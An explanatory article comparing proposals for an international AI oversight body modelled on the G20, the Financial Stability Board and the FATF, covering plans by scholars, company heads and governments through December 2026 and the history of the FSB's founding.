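# Proposals to model international AI governance on the G20 and the Financial Stability Board

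## How the G20 and the Financial Stability Board work

Since 2019 a number of politicians, scholars and former officials have proposed that governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) internationally the way they have overseen finance since the 2008 crisis. Finance is overseen by a network of national agencies, such as central banks and securities commissions, rather than by a world regulator. These agencies agree common rules directly with each other and apply them through their own domestic powers, while heads of government give the network its political direction. The two central bodies are the G20 and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), neither of which is based on a treaty. The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and the committees that write financial rules.

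Bodies such as the G20 and the Financial Stability Board produce soft law, meaning international commitments that are not legally binding but that governments expect each other to follow. The usual alternative is a treaty agency, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states create by ratifying a treaty.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, though several governments have renamed theirs. In *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on what AI policy might learn from older international institutions, Microsoft described an agreement between the American and British institutes to cooperate on research, standards and testing as a sign of tremendous progress. Most of the institutes have no power to regulate anyone, whereas a bank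 supervisor can order a bank to change its conduct.

### The G20

The G20's members account for 85% of the world's output, over 75% of its trade and about two-thirds of its people, according to the South African Government's *G20 Presidency* page. The group's finance ministers have met since 1999 and its leaders since 2008. The leaders set up the FSB in April 2009 to succeed the Financial Stability Forum.

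The G20 has no permanent secretariat or staff. One member holds the presidency for a year and sets the agenda, with some help from the previous and next holders. *The G20*, published by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), explains that each leader sends a personal emissary, known as a sherpa, to negotiate the summit's agenda and substance during the year. Finance ministers and central bank governors meet on a separate track, and most of the FSB's business goes through them.

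The G20 has no staff to carry work over from one year to the next, so a great deal depends on the host. South Africa chaired about 130 official meetings in 2025, 25 of them at ministerial level, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat*, a November 2026 article on what the African Union has gained from membership. The United States, which held the presidency next, scheduled five ministerial meetings and dropped most of South Africa's agenda. It also did not invite South Africa to the December 2026 summit in Miami. South Africa maintains that it is still a full member, but the G20 has no treaty it can invoke.

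All G20 members have to agree to a declaration, according to *What is the G20* (2025) from the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank. The United Nations General Assembly, by contrast, decides by a vote of its member countries. In practice, a G20 member can withhold support from part of a text without blocking the rest. China did this with four paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement at their 2026 meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, Mereja reports. The resulting texts are political promises that no court can enforce.

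### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB exists because of systemic risk, the risk that one firm's failure will spread and damage the whole system. In 2008 the collapse of a few large institutions disrupted economies across the world, and no national supervisor could see all of the disruption. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), which the G20 leaders endorsed, the board must look for weak points in the global financial system, coordinate the work of the committees that write financial rules, and monitor whether members carry out what they have agreed. This monitoring includes peer reviews, in which officials from other members assess one member's rules and supervision.

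The members of the Financial Stability Board are institutions rather than countries. A country's finance ministry and central bank are members, and often its main market regulator is too. The United States, for example, is represented by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Members come from the European Union and from 24 countries and jurisdictions: the 19 countries of the G20 plus Spain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong. The African Union, which took its G20 seat in 2023, is not a member, so South Africa's two institutions are the only African ones. Four international institutions also belong: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks. The remaining members are six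 specialist committees, including the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, and its counterparts for securities markets and insurance.

The FSB (2026) reported 70 member institutions in its latest annual financial report. Officials from about 70 other jurisdictions take part in six regional groups, where they can discuss the board's plans but do not decide on them.

The plenary, the meeting of all members, makes the FSB's decisions. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* page lists its current members as 59 representatives of national and European authorities, six from the international institutions and eight from the specialist bodies. A jurisdiction's number of seats reflects the size of its economy, its financial markets and how it organises its own supervision, so the United States has three seats and Hong Kong has one. The number of seats matters less than it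 would in a parliament, because the plenary decides by consensus rather than by vote.

Who sits in those seats matters more. The charter requires central bank governors or their immediate deputies, the heads or deputy heads of the main supervisors, and deputy finance ministers. The people who agree to a recommendation in the plenary are therefore largely the people who can act on it at home. This is probably the hardest feature of the FSB for an AI body to copy today. A plenary of AI safety institutes would bring together people who know a great deal about frontier models but who, in most countries, could not turn an agreement into a rule.

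The FSB is an association under Swiss law with a small permanent office at the BIS in Basel. At the end of March 2026 it had the equivalent of 37.6 full-time staff, most of them on secondment from member authorities. Running it cost 15.2 million Swiss francs over the year. The BIS paid 14.9 million of this, and the IMF and Hong Kong's monetary authority covered the rest by providing staff. The FSB owns no assets. Its funding agreement with the BIS runs to January 2028 and renews itself unless one side gives a year's notice. The chair serves a three-year term, renewable once, and reports to the G20, usually by letter. The current chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England and is not paid by the FSB. He sent *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) in October, ahead of their meeting in Bangkok.

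Article 23 of the FSB's charter says that the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer review, but the charter sets no fines or other penalties for those who don't. The plenary makes decisions by consensus, including decisions about who can be a member. Russia is an example of how the FSB handles a serious rupture. The Russian finance ministry and central bank are still listed as members, but Russian officials have agreed not to attend meetings for the time being.

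### One decision, from the summit to national law

The reform of derivatives markets shows how the parts of this system work together. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Before 2008, banks traded enormous quantities of them over the counter, meaning directly with each other instead of on an exchange, so when one bank failed, its trading partners bore the loss. The G20 leaders wanted standardised contracts to go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and absorbs the loss if one of them defaults. For other contracts, they wanted each side to post margin, which is collateral the other side can keep if its partner fails.

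The G20 leaders provided the mandate by calling for the margin rules in 2011. Any one of them could have blocked the wording or opted out of it.

The FSB then acted as coordinator. On the clearing commitment, it asked each member jurisdiction to state how it meant to comply and passed a summary to the G20, according to *Financial Stability Board reports to G20 on progress of financial regulatory reforms*, a notice from CLMR, a research centre at the University of New South Wales. The FSB's plenary decides by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision at this step. The FSB also cannot give orders to the committees that write the standards. They report to it on their work, but its charter protects their independence. The FSB may develop a standard itself, in collaboration with them, only where no such committee covers a field or where a problem cuts across several fields.

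Two existing committees, the Basel Committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), wrote the margin standard together and published it in September 2013. Both are standard-setting bodies, committees of specialists that write common rules for others to adopt. The specialists can refuse what they think is unworkable or settle for something weaker than the G20 leaders had in mind.

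The standard was still not binding, so national authorities had to write it into their own regulations. They did so in phases, the last of which took effect in September 2022, eleven years after the leaders' call. The two committees later reviewed the result, found no material problems and proposed no changes, according to Mondo Visione, a financial markets news service. They were reviewing their own work, but a wider review for the G20 also rated the derivatives reforms largely complete.

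The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) looks at national implementation more widely, and derivatives are one of the better cases. Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB and former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, chaired the review and found a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation". Basel III, the package of bank rules that followed the crisis, was still not fully implemented after nearly two decades. The review accepts that each jurisdiction decides when and how to implement recommendations, so the FSB can only point out that every member agreed to them.

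Agreed measures most often fail at the national step. A country can refuse there by doing nothing for ten years, whereas a refusal at a summit or in the plenary happens in front of its peers. Quarles's final report, published in October 2026, traced the failures mainly to differences in national law, market structure and political capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian news article that draws on Reuters. The report also put some of the blame on the FSB for drafting recommendations without enough regard to those differences. Quarles had once run the FSB, and the four officials who assisted him on the interim report all sat in its plenary, so a verdict that mostly blames national governments suits them. Still, insiders would hardly want to invent the basic finding that members often don't do what they agreed to do.

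In the same report, Quarles made a recommendation that is relevant to AI. He advised the FSB to begin by default with high-level principles for emerging risks, and to move to detailed requirements only as it understands the risk better.

### Bodies that people confuse with the FSB

The Basel Committee is the body most easily confused with the FSB, since the BIS hosts both in the same city. The committee deals only with banks, and it writes the rules itself. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) covers meetings that both bodies held in the same month, and the committee's decisions were more specific. The committee agreed, among other things, that supervisors may let banks give claims on a Latin American development lender a risk weight of zero, which means holding no capital against them. The FSB chose its priorities for 2027, which include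 AI, stablecoins (digital tokens whose issuers promise a steady value), cross-border payments and financial firms other than banks.

The IMF is a treaty agency that lends to governments in trouble and has its own money and a large staff. It is one of many members of the FSB and would work in much the same way if the FSB disappeared. The two run joint exercises to identify emerging risks, and FSB peer reviewers use the IMF's published assessments of national financial sectors as evidence.

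The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for combating money laundering, reviews countries against them and publishes lists of those that fall short. It is not a member of the FSB, though it also relies on soft law. People who speak of "the financial model" for AI sometimes mean the FATF's lists more than anything the FSB does.

The FSB's own work on AI also causes confusion, because it covers how financial firms use AI, not how developers should build or release frontier models. Portfolio reports that the board revised its non-binding guidance in October 2026. The guidance now says firms should set clear, risk-based thresholds for when an AI agent has to ask a person for approval. The board also removed a line telling firms to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not think as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank supervisor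 can adopt such guidance under its existing powers, but an AI body modelled on the FSB would have to deal with the companies that make the models.

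## Proposals for an AI body on this model

A stability board for AI is any proposed AI body modelled on the FSB, whatever its name. Robert Fay of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one in 2019. By December 2026, scholars, former officials, the head of a company and a prime minister had proposed at least eight more plans that draw on the way governments oversee finance.

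The proposals draw on different parts of the financial system. Fay wanted a board that would coordinate national authorities, as the FSB does. Shlomit Wagman and Robert Trager took the FATF as their model because countries that ignore its standards face consequences. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for an American-led forum that would give access to AI to those who follow its rules. The Canadian government has used the FSB's name for a body that would test AI models before companies release them, although the FSB does no comparable testing.

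### Boards that coordinate

Fay and Medhora set out Fay's idea in full in *A global governance framework for digital technologies* in 2021, during Italy's G20 presidency. They compared the big social media platforms with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s. Both had grown quickly across borders under rules that were largely their own, and governments had trusted self-interest and reputation to keep them in check. When this failed with the banks, the G20 turned the weak Financial Stability Forum into the FSB. Fay and Medhora wanted the G20 to create a Digital Stability Board in the same way, without a treaty.

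The new board would cover big data, AI and digital platforms. A plenary would meet about once a year to set objectives and check on progress. The FSB's plenary is made up of officials, but Fay and Medhora wanted each meeting of the new plenary to include discussions with civil society groups and the platforms. Both would also join the working groups that report to the plenary and, through it, to the G20.

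Fay and Medhora proposed five tasks for the board. It would coordinate standards, regulation and policy on matters from privacy to electoral integrity, and monitor their implementation. It would also assess new risks, test new kinds of regulation in sandboxes (controlled trials supervised by a regulator), and share good practice with national governments and other international organisations. They suggested starting with technical standards, because these can fill a gap while legislators catch up and often become part of law later. Several organisations were already writing them, but nobody was coordinating the work.

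Parts of Fay and Medhora's proposal go beyond what the FSB does. They wanted the platforms themselves to undergo peer review and the board to see the platforms' data and algorithms. They expected the platforms to resist, but argued that financial regulators already have this kind of access. National supervisors do, because national law lets them demand information from banks, but the FSB has no such power of its own. A digital board would therefore depend on each member having a regulator that could ask for the information on its behalf.

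Fay and Medhora proposed no penalty for governments that ignore the Digital Stability Board. They called the old Financial Stability Forum a "talk shop" and complained that nothing compelled countries to act on its advice, but no law compels the members of its successor, the FSB, either. The FSB gained a stronger structure, a broader mandate and the attention of the G20's leaders, and the Digital Stability Board would have had the same. Members could also adapt the board's rules to their own values, which would make it easier for the United States, the EU and China to join but would also mean that joining changed less.

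Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi had made a related proposal in 2020 for a G20 coordinating committee on the governance of AI, which would plan and coordinate how governments reduce the risks of AI. They chose the G20 because it brings together the largest economies and their top political leaders. Fay and Medhora gave a more practical reason, that the G20 had already created one such body and set its priorities. A committee is a smaller request than a new board, but it would need staff from elsewhere because the G20 has none.

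In August 2023 Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) called their general approach "technoprudentialism", adapting "macroprudential", a term for financial regulation that protects the system as a whole rather than individual banks. Eurasia Group, in *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023), defined technoprudentialism as identifying and reducing the systemic risks of new technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted developers to have to prove that a system is safe above some reasonable threshold.

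Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three arrangements and took the FSB as a model for only one of them, the Geotechnology Stability Board. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish the facts about AI. The United States and China would agree on limits to their rivalry, perhaps using arms-control methods to monitor chips and data centres. The board would deal with crises. National regulators and standard-setting bodies would support it, and it would pool their expertise to prevent or contain disruption caused by AI.

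They also gave their board more power than the FSB has. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, which they compared to banks whose failure could bring down others. Companies would attend summits and sign agreements, but governments would keep a final veto. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open-source model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

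Bremmer and Suleyman said only that this power would rest on government support, without explaining where it would come from. An order to remove a model works only if a treaty or national law requires someone to obey it, and a G20 communiqué is neither. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, pointed out in July 2026 that no authority can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model runs on. Removing the best-known copy would at most slow the model's spread.

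Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI rules must cover every country, because a single badly governed one could let out the model that does the damage. The FSB doesn't offer that coverage. Its membership is limited to 24 jurisdictions and the EU, which is tolerable in finance because most of the world's banking goes through them. Suleyman's own company would have had a say in the governance he and Bremmer proposed, though they did warn that companies might use such influence against the public interest.

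### Rule-setters with penalties

Banks become wary of doing business in countries that the FATF lists as falling short of its standards. Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and his co-authors adapted this approach to AI in a 2023 report on the international governance of civilian AI. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual projects, as meeting international standards of oversight. Governments could put pressure on uncertified countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from those countries and by refusing to sell them specialised hardware.

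Wagman (May 2026) drew on her own experience of the FATF to argue for its model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. She chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and has since founded the company Integria AI. She thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong comparison because nuclear weapons came out of state programmes with identifiable facilities and verifiable tests, whereas private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure already spread around the world. In her view, these companies are more like banks, which compete across borders and share risks that none of them can contain alone.

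She argues for an outside body because competition discourages restraint. A company that slows down alone only loses ground to its rival, and a government that restrains its own companies while China's carry on is in the same position. Everyone sees the risk, but nobody wants to bear the whole burden of reducing it.

Wagman's scheme would begin with broad norms on risks that governments already agree about. Officials would turn the norms into criteria for judging real-world results, because a list of required technical processes would be obsolete within months. Independent panels from the public and private sectors would then assess whether companies and states met the criteria. Those that did would gain trust, market access and cooperation, while the others would face growing disadvantages. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but thinks only a broader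 coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

Unlike the FATF, which assesses governments and leaves banks to national supervisors, Wagman's panels would assess companies as well as governments. The assessors would include people from the private sector, so AI companies might end up judging their competitors. She left open who would set the consequences of non-compliance and how governments would found the body, though she praised the financial system for changing behaviour without decades of treaty ratification.

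In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, Trager sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI development. He thinks governments could build a standards body within months, and that it could start the way the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) did. A G7 summit created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in its declaration. A summit or a meeting of ministers could found the AI body with a similar text.

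Members would then adopt safety standards together and write them into national rules. In Trager's examples, governments could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. They could also allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with very little human involvement, only under strict supervision and where people can stop it. Trager wants the body to revise its standards quickly after an incident, as the FATF did when it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of 11 September 2001.

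The body would certify countries that met the standards and flag those that did not. It would not send inspectors to companies. Trager argues that officials could find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents just by reading American statutes and executive orders. They would also get data from the firms that supply computing power to frontier developers, and some developers would share information with them directly.

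Statutes would show whether a country had adopted a rule, but enforcement would be harder to check. Quarles's review of the FSB's members found that governments often stall after agreeing to something, and a country can also pass a rule and then neglect it. The data Trager proposes collecting from computing providers might reveal some of these failures, if the providers' own governments required them to share it.

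Members could refuse to import AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries, and to export what such countries need to build AI. The Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. Germany could hold back optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. Middle-sized economies hold most of the leverage on his list, so they could start without either superpower. Taiwan would be awkward to include, since it belongs to neither the G20 nor the FSB and China would probably object to its joining as a state.

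Trager named the international organisations for aviation and shipping as models alongside the FATF. Those two are based on treaties, so only the FATF among his examples supports the claim about speed.

### An American-led forum and a US–China exchange

On 17 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders at a summit in Évian, France, and asked for common standards. Two weeks later Sam Altman published his own proposal in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, impartially analyse the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and act as a check on AI companies, whose commercial pressures can lead to unsafe racing.

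Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. Microsoft's 2024 collection of case studies had covered institutions from the same fields. The IAEA has inspectors and a treaty, while the financial standard-setters have neither. Altman did not choose between these precedents. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of how a company trains a model inside a data centre.

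His forum does have a sanction, since it would make AI technology available to the countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, and others would presumably go without. But the forum would not really control access to that technology. TechCentral reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary put two new models from the developer Anthropic under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later. A country could follow all of the forum's rules and still lose access to American models because of a decision in Washington.

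Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, responded to the companies' offer on the day Altman's article appeared. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he advised governments to accept it provided that they and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. He also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat smaller competitors that need access to their models and computing power. Wheeler pointed to the FATF's blacklist and to the Basel Committee's capital rules, which national regulators enforce. He mistakenly credited the G7 with creating the Basel Committee after the 2008 crisis, but it has existed since 1974. The Basel example is also weaker than he suggests, because members still have not fully implemented Basel III.

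Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed something much smaller in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that this should be a regular exchange between technical experts in government agencies, with no bargaining. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure.

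MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source policy off the agenda. Their caution comes partly from a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. They hope for results like the statement Presidents Biden and Xi made later in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, in which neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's.

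MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the exchange could grow over time into what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls a transgovernmental network, in which regulators are in regular contact, as they are in the FSB and the Basel Committee. But they want their forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", with no treaty or even shared norms. Its members would meet regularly but would not set common rules, which is the purpose of the Basel meetings. Countries would have no obligations to the forum and would face no consequences for ignoring it. That may be why it is the easiest of these plans to start.

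### Canada's technology stability board

Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. In a Bloomberg interview in September 2026, he said that AI needed coordination and that it would make sense to set up a technology stability board modelled on the FSB, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Carney propone organismo globale per la stabilità tecnologica per l'IA*. He did not offer a charter or a list of members.

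His AI minister, Evan Solomon, took it to other governments within days. He met G20 ministers on 18 September and spoke to his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon said the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. He also said safe AI would require global regulation "in the sense of model testing and evaluation".

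Solomon was describing a different institution from the one Carney had named. The FSB does not examine or approve financial products, and national supervisors examine the banks. A board that tested frontier models would need engineers, secure computing facilities and access to unreleased systems, either with the companies' permission or by law, while a board like the FSB would need only officials from governments that already had those things. The two approaches could be combined if national AI safety institutes did the testing and the board agreed on common methods, but Solomon has not said that this is the plan.

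Solomon may have known the idea before Carney took it up, though there is no evidence that the Canadian proposal came from Bremmer and Suleyman's. In 2023, when Solomon was publisher of GZERO Media, they joined him there for a special report on governing AI, which Eurasia Group's page lists next to their article.

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, also proposed a global system of oversight that month, in a two-page paper. According to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, leaders settled this partly by text message. Støre said that Carney had replied to him within ten minutes that Canada would join. The American government did not join. President Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI,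 and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new structures of global governance.

When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, such as planned rules for chatbots, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. He also mentioned $150 million for AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

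The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. They agreed to cooperate more closely, discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, and said they would consider common methods for assessing risk. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* does not mention a stability board. Such a board might do common risk assessment, so the ministers may have started on part of its work without one.

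Carney then sought China's support, meeting Xi on 17 November. The Canadian record of the meeting mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). AFP reported that he had proposed ways of monitoring AI and of sharing lessons from incidents. The next day, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he urged governments to coordinate their oversight. He called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

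A week later, Bailey, who now holds Carney's old job at the FSB, asked for something close to Solomon's version. Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, published by Reuters, reports that he spoke as governor of the Bank of England and called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after their release. Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*, a Romanian summary of a Politico article, adds that he wanted access to the American companies' latest models. It also connects his remarks with Britain's plans for the G20 presidency, and reports that he supported Prime Minister Andy Burnham's wish to put AI at the centre of national strategy. Britain might become a second host for the idea, though Bailey did not say who should organise the testing.

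On 3 December 2026 Solomon said that the need for a board had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to set something up very quickly. He was speaking days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether governments had confirmed the board or it was still theoretical. "We're working with our allies," he said. The $2 million he announced that day for cyber defence research went to Canada's own AI safety institute. Eleven weeks after Carney's interview, no members, rules or penalties had been announced for the technology stability board.

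### Who would represent each country

Gabriela Ramos, who was the OECD's chief of staff and its sherpa to the G20, raised a problem in October 2026 that applies to almost all of these plans. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, she wrote that the Basel Committee works because its members are officials with roughly the same mandate and responsibilities. AI has no equivalent group of officials. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. A plenary of digital ministers would therefore have the same weakness as a plenary of AI safety institutes.

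Ramos argued that governments should decide what an international AI body has to do, then give it the expertise and money to do it. She named the International Energy Agency, the FATF and an OECD-led framework on corporate tax as bodies that governments had created when they wanted to solve a problem. The tax framework produced a global minimum rate of 15% in 2021, but by her account the effort unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States from the deal.

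She started from the Norwegian and Finnish plan, which by then had the support of more than 20 other countries and included an international agency for frontier AI. She would add mandatory registries of risks and an emergency mechanism. She would also give the institution an independent technical body like the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which assesses how well each country meets its obligations. Members approve each assessment by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot veto it alone. Countries may meet the standard through different laws as long as the results are equivalent.

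Unlike the FSB's full consensus, consensus minus one would prevent a member from blocking an unfavorable report on itself, though the report would still carry no fine. The rule comes from a treaty whose parties had accepted legal obligations before their compliance was assessed. Members of a body without a treaty would have to give up their veto voluntarily.

### Hassabis's American standards body

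Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July 2026 that also borrows from finance but is not modelled on the FSB. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, identify its model as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA and the US government oversees it, whereas the FSB links the authorities of many countries.

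Hassabis's body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for deceptive behaviour. AI companies would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, every frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, wherever its developer was based. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, according to TechCentral. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

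The penalty in this plan is exclusion from the American market, which the US government could impose without asking any other country. No other government would have a seat on the board, and Hassabis did not explain how the body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. If Congress or the White House created the body, it could become one of the national authorities that a stability board brings together, but it might not have its own seat there. FINRA has no seat at the FSB, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, holds a US seat.

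### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Members | Founding | Work | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Stability Board, Fay and Medhora (2021, after Fay's 2019 version) | Governments and regulators, with platforms and civil society in working groups | The G20 creates it without a treaty | Coordinates standards, monitors their use, assesses risks, reviews platforms | No penalty |
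| Coordinating committee for AI, Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi (2020) | G20 members | The G20 sets it up | Plans and coordinates the reduction of AI risks | No legal penalty, since G20 decisions do not bind |
| Geotechnology Stability Board, Bremmer and Suleyman (August 2023) | Experts with the backing of national regulators; companies take part | Government support, no founding act specified | Prevents and contains AI crises | The board removes dangerous models or directs national authorities to do so |
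| FATF model, Wagman (May 2026) | A coalition such as the G20, with a US–China understanding | Governments and international organisations convene it | Sets norms; expert panels assess states and companies | Rising costs and worse market access |
| International forum, Altman (July 2026) | Governments, technical experts and others, led by the United States | Not specified | Sets standards, analyses capabilities and risks | No access to the technology |
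| Transgovernmental network, MacCarthy and Schonander (July 2026) | The United States and China, others later | Grows out of the dialogue agreed in May 2026 | Exchanges testing methods and safety techniques | None |
| Technology stability board, Carney and Solomon (September 2026) | Not announced; talks with G7 and G20 ministers | Not announced | Coordination in Carney's version, testing before release in Solomon's | Not announced |
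| International AI body, Ramos (October 2026) | Open, because few countries have a suitable authority | Governments agree on its tasks first | Sets standards, keeps risk registries, assesses countries, responds to emergencies | A critical assessment that the country cannot block alone |
| Standards body, Trager (December 2026) | Countries that sign up, possibly before the United States and China | A summit or ministerial declaration | Sets safety standards and certifies countries | Public listing and refusal of trade in AI products, chips and equipment |

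## Building on forums that exist before a crisis

Wagman and Trager both recommend the financial model partly because governments can set it up quickly. The G20's leaders founded the FSB less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and no parliament had to ratify anything. But the G20's finance ministers and the Financial Stability Forum had both been meeting since 1999, so the leaders could enlarge and rename bodies that already had members, contacts and working habits. How quickly governments could found a stability board for AI depends partly on whether AI has similar forums, and partly on how much such forums contributed in 2008.

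### From Lehman Brothers to the first FSB meeting

Both forums were a response to an earlier crisis. In 1997 and 1998 the currencies of Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea collapsed and Russia defaulted on its debt. The G7's finance ministers asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, how national supervisors could work together better. He proposed the Financial Stability Forum. The ministers approved it in February 1999, and it first met that April. The G20's finance ministers first met in Berlin that December, because the crisis had shown that the G7 could not deal with such problems without the large emerging economies.

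By 2008 the Forum's members came from 12 countries and jurisdictions, none of them a large emerging economy. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, the Forum gave the G7's finance ministers 67 recommendations for responding to the crisis, on subjects such as bank capital and credit ratings. The G20 leaders drew on them for their first action plan that November.

| Date | Days after Lehman's collapse | Event |
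|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2008 | 0 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 11 October 2008 | 26 | G20 finance ministers hold an emergency meeting in Washington |
| 8 November 2008 | 54 | G20 finance ministers open their regular yearly meeting in São Paulo |
| 15 November 2008 | 61 | G20 leaders, at their first summit, in Washington, call on the Forum to admit emerging economies |
| 12 March 2009 | 178 | The Forum announces that it will admit the remaining G20 countries, Spain and the European Commission |
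| 2 April 2009 | 199 | G20 leaders in London turn the Forum into the FSB |
| 26 June 2009 | 284 | The FSB opens its first meeting in Basel |
| 25 September 2009 | 375 | G20 leaders in Pittsburgh endorse the FSB's first charter |

The FSB kept the Forum's office in Basel, its secretary general and its chair, Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy. It also kept the practice of bringing together finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and standard-setting bodies. It added emerging economies as members and a direct link to heads of government. Members also promised to undergo peer review, whereas the Forum had mainly been a place to exchange information.

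### What made the response fast

Using an existing forum saved the leaders an argument about whom to invite. When Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, called for a summit in September 2008, he had in mind the G8 and a few large emerging economies. President George W. Bush instead invited the G20, whose membership had been set nine years earlier. Spain was not a member, but it attended the Washington summit because France gave up one of its two seats.

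Bush's decision suggests another explanation for the speed, that the United States wanted a summit and offered to host it. Other governments also didn't need persuading that the crisis was their problem. By mid-October 2008 Britain, Germany, France and the Netherlands had all announced bank rescues, and world output shrank in 2009.

One crisis isn't enough to tell which of these causes mattered most, but other episodes in finance provide more evidence. The FATF had no predecessor, yet it published a full set of 40 recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the G7 founded it. That is about as long as the FSB took to hold its first meeting after Lehman collapsed. The Basel Committee had no predecessor either. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up before the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed that June. The founders of the FATF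 and the Basel Committee already met regularly and could decide without a treaty.

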